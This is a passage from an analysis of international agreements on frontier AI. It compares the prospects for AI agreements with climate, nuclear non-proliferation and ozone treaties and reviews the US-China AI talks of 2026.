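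Military uses make an AI agreement harder to achieve. A country can let foreigners inspect its power stations without revealing much, but it would hesitate to let a rival's inspectors into a data centre that also does intelligence work. Exempting military systems would make an agreement easier to sign but leave the most dangerous part of the AI race unregulated. Time is also short, and the Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years to come into force after countries adopted it.

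### Nuclear agreements

Arms control has faced these difficulties too, and some writers, including Newman, think nuclear agreements may be the better model. Like AI, nuclear weapons give their owners a military advantage, could cause a catastrophe, and have drawn rivals into a race, yet rivals have agreed to limit them.

The central agreement is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them, in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise by five nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Belfield's proposal follows this design, with chips in place of uranium and an international AI agency in place of the IAEA.

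The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty relies on a physical difference between peaceful and military uses of uranium. Most power stations use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapons usually need about 90%. Inspectors can measure the enrichment level and weigh the material to check whether any is missing. AI models have no comparable physical difference between peaceful and harmful uses, and an inspector could not detect a theft by looking for missing material, because copying a model leaves the original in place.

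*Why AGI is not like climate change* adds that nuclear deterrence depends on the ability to strike back after an attack, which a country might lose if its rival built superintelligence first. Governments had decades to develop nuclear diplomacy but may have only a few years to do the same for AI. The danger of losing control of one's own AI deters less than the threat of retaliation, because people disagree about whether that danger is real.

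*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, objects instead that treating AI like a sudden nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. It compares AI to nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause after a nuclear war. This comparison fits the slowly accumulating harm that Kasirzadeh describes, but a government that relied on it would be unprepared for a sudden loss of control over AI.

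Nuclear treaties are a better guide than climate treaties to what an agreement on frontier AI training should contain, because they had to deal with a few powerful states, military secrets and inspections, and climate treaties did not. Their record is mixed, however. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, including North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

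### Talks between the United States and China

The agreement between the United States and China so far resembles the early steps of nuclear diplomacy. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed to begin new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Former American officials told Chow that the talks could also give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses, which gives the United States a self-interested reason to attend.

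In September the American and Chinese governments set up a regular dialogue and a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their announcements, which are nearly identical, but the American one refers to "super intelligence", the term President Trump prefers to "AI". Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

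Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This agreement is broader than a 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how the new agreement will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

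None of these agreements limits what a developer may build. The alert channel could stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it does not make racing less attractive. The most promising part may be a plan Bessent described in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) for the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. If both used the same tests and got the same alarming results, their estimates of the risk would move closer together, and the racing tables show how much depends on whether those estimates agree.

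GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* argues that states almost never begin with a comprehensive agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first treaty limiting nuclear arsenals in 1972. Scientists from both sides had been meeting since 1957 at the Pugwash conferences, which Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits with influencing several arms treaties. The GCSP paper also recommends that companies report critical incidents within about 72 hours, as other dangerous industries do.

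### What slow diplomacy can still teach

Newman similarly concluded from the climate movement that people should build organisations and relationships before they know exactly what they will need them for. His example was the American climate law of 2022, which offered hundreds of billions of dollars in subsidies. Many of its details came from groups that had spent years working on policy and getting to know politicians. The example is weaker now in one respect, because Congress repealed much of the law in 2025.

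Climate diplomacy also shows that a country's position can change. China refused binding limits for years and contributed to the collapse of the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit. It is still the largest emitter, but *Notes from the other existential risk* reports that it now makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable capacity than all other countries combined. China changed largely because clean energy became a profitable industry. AI safety has no comparable industry yet, so China's shift on climate is a reason to keep it in AI talks, but not to expect the same result.

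Countries did not need decades to agree on limits to protect the ozone layer once the evidence was strong. This precedent matters for AI, which may develop too quickly for decades of negotiation. In March 1985 countries signed the Vienna Convention, which contained no limits on CFCs and mostly committed them to research and further talks. Two months later British scientists reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Negotiators already had a forum and a scientific process to work with, and they agreed on binding limits in September 1987.
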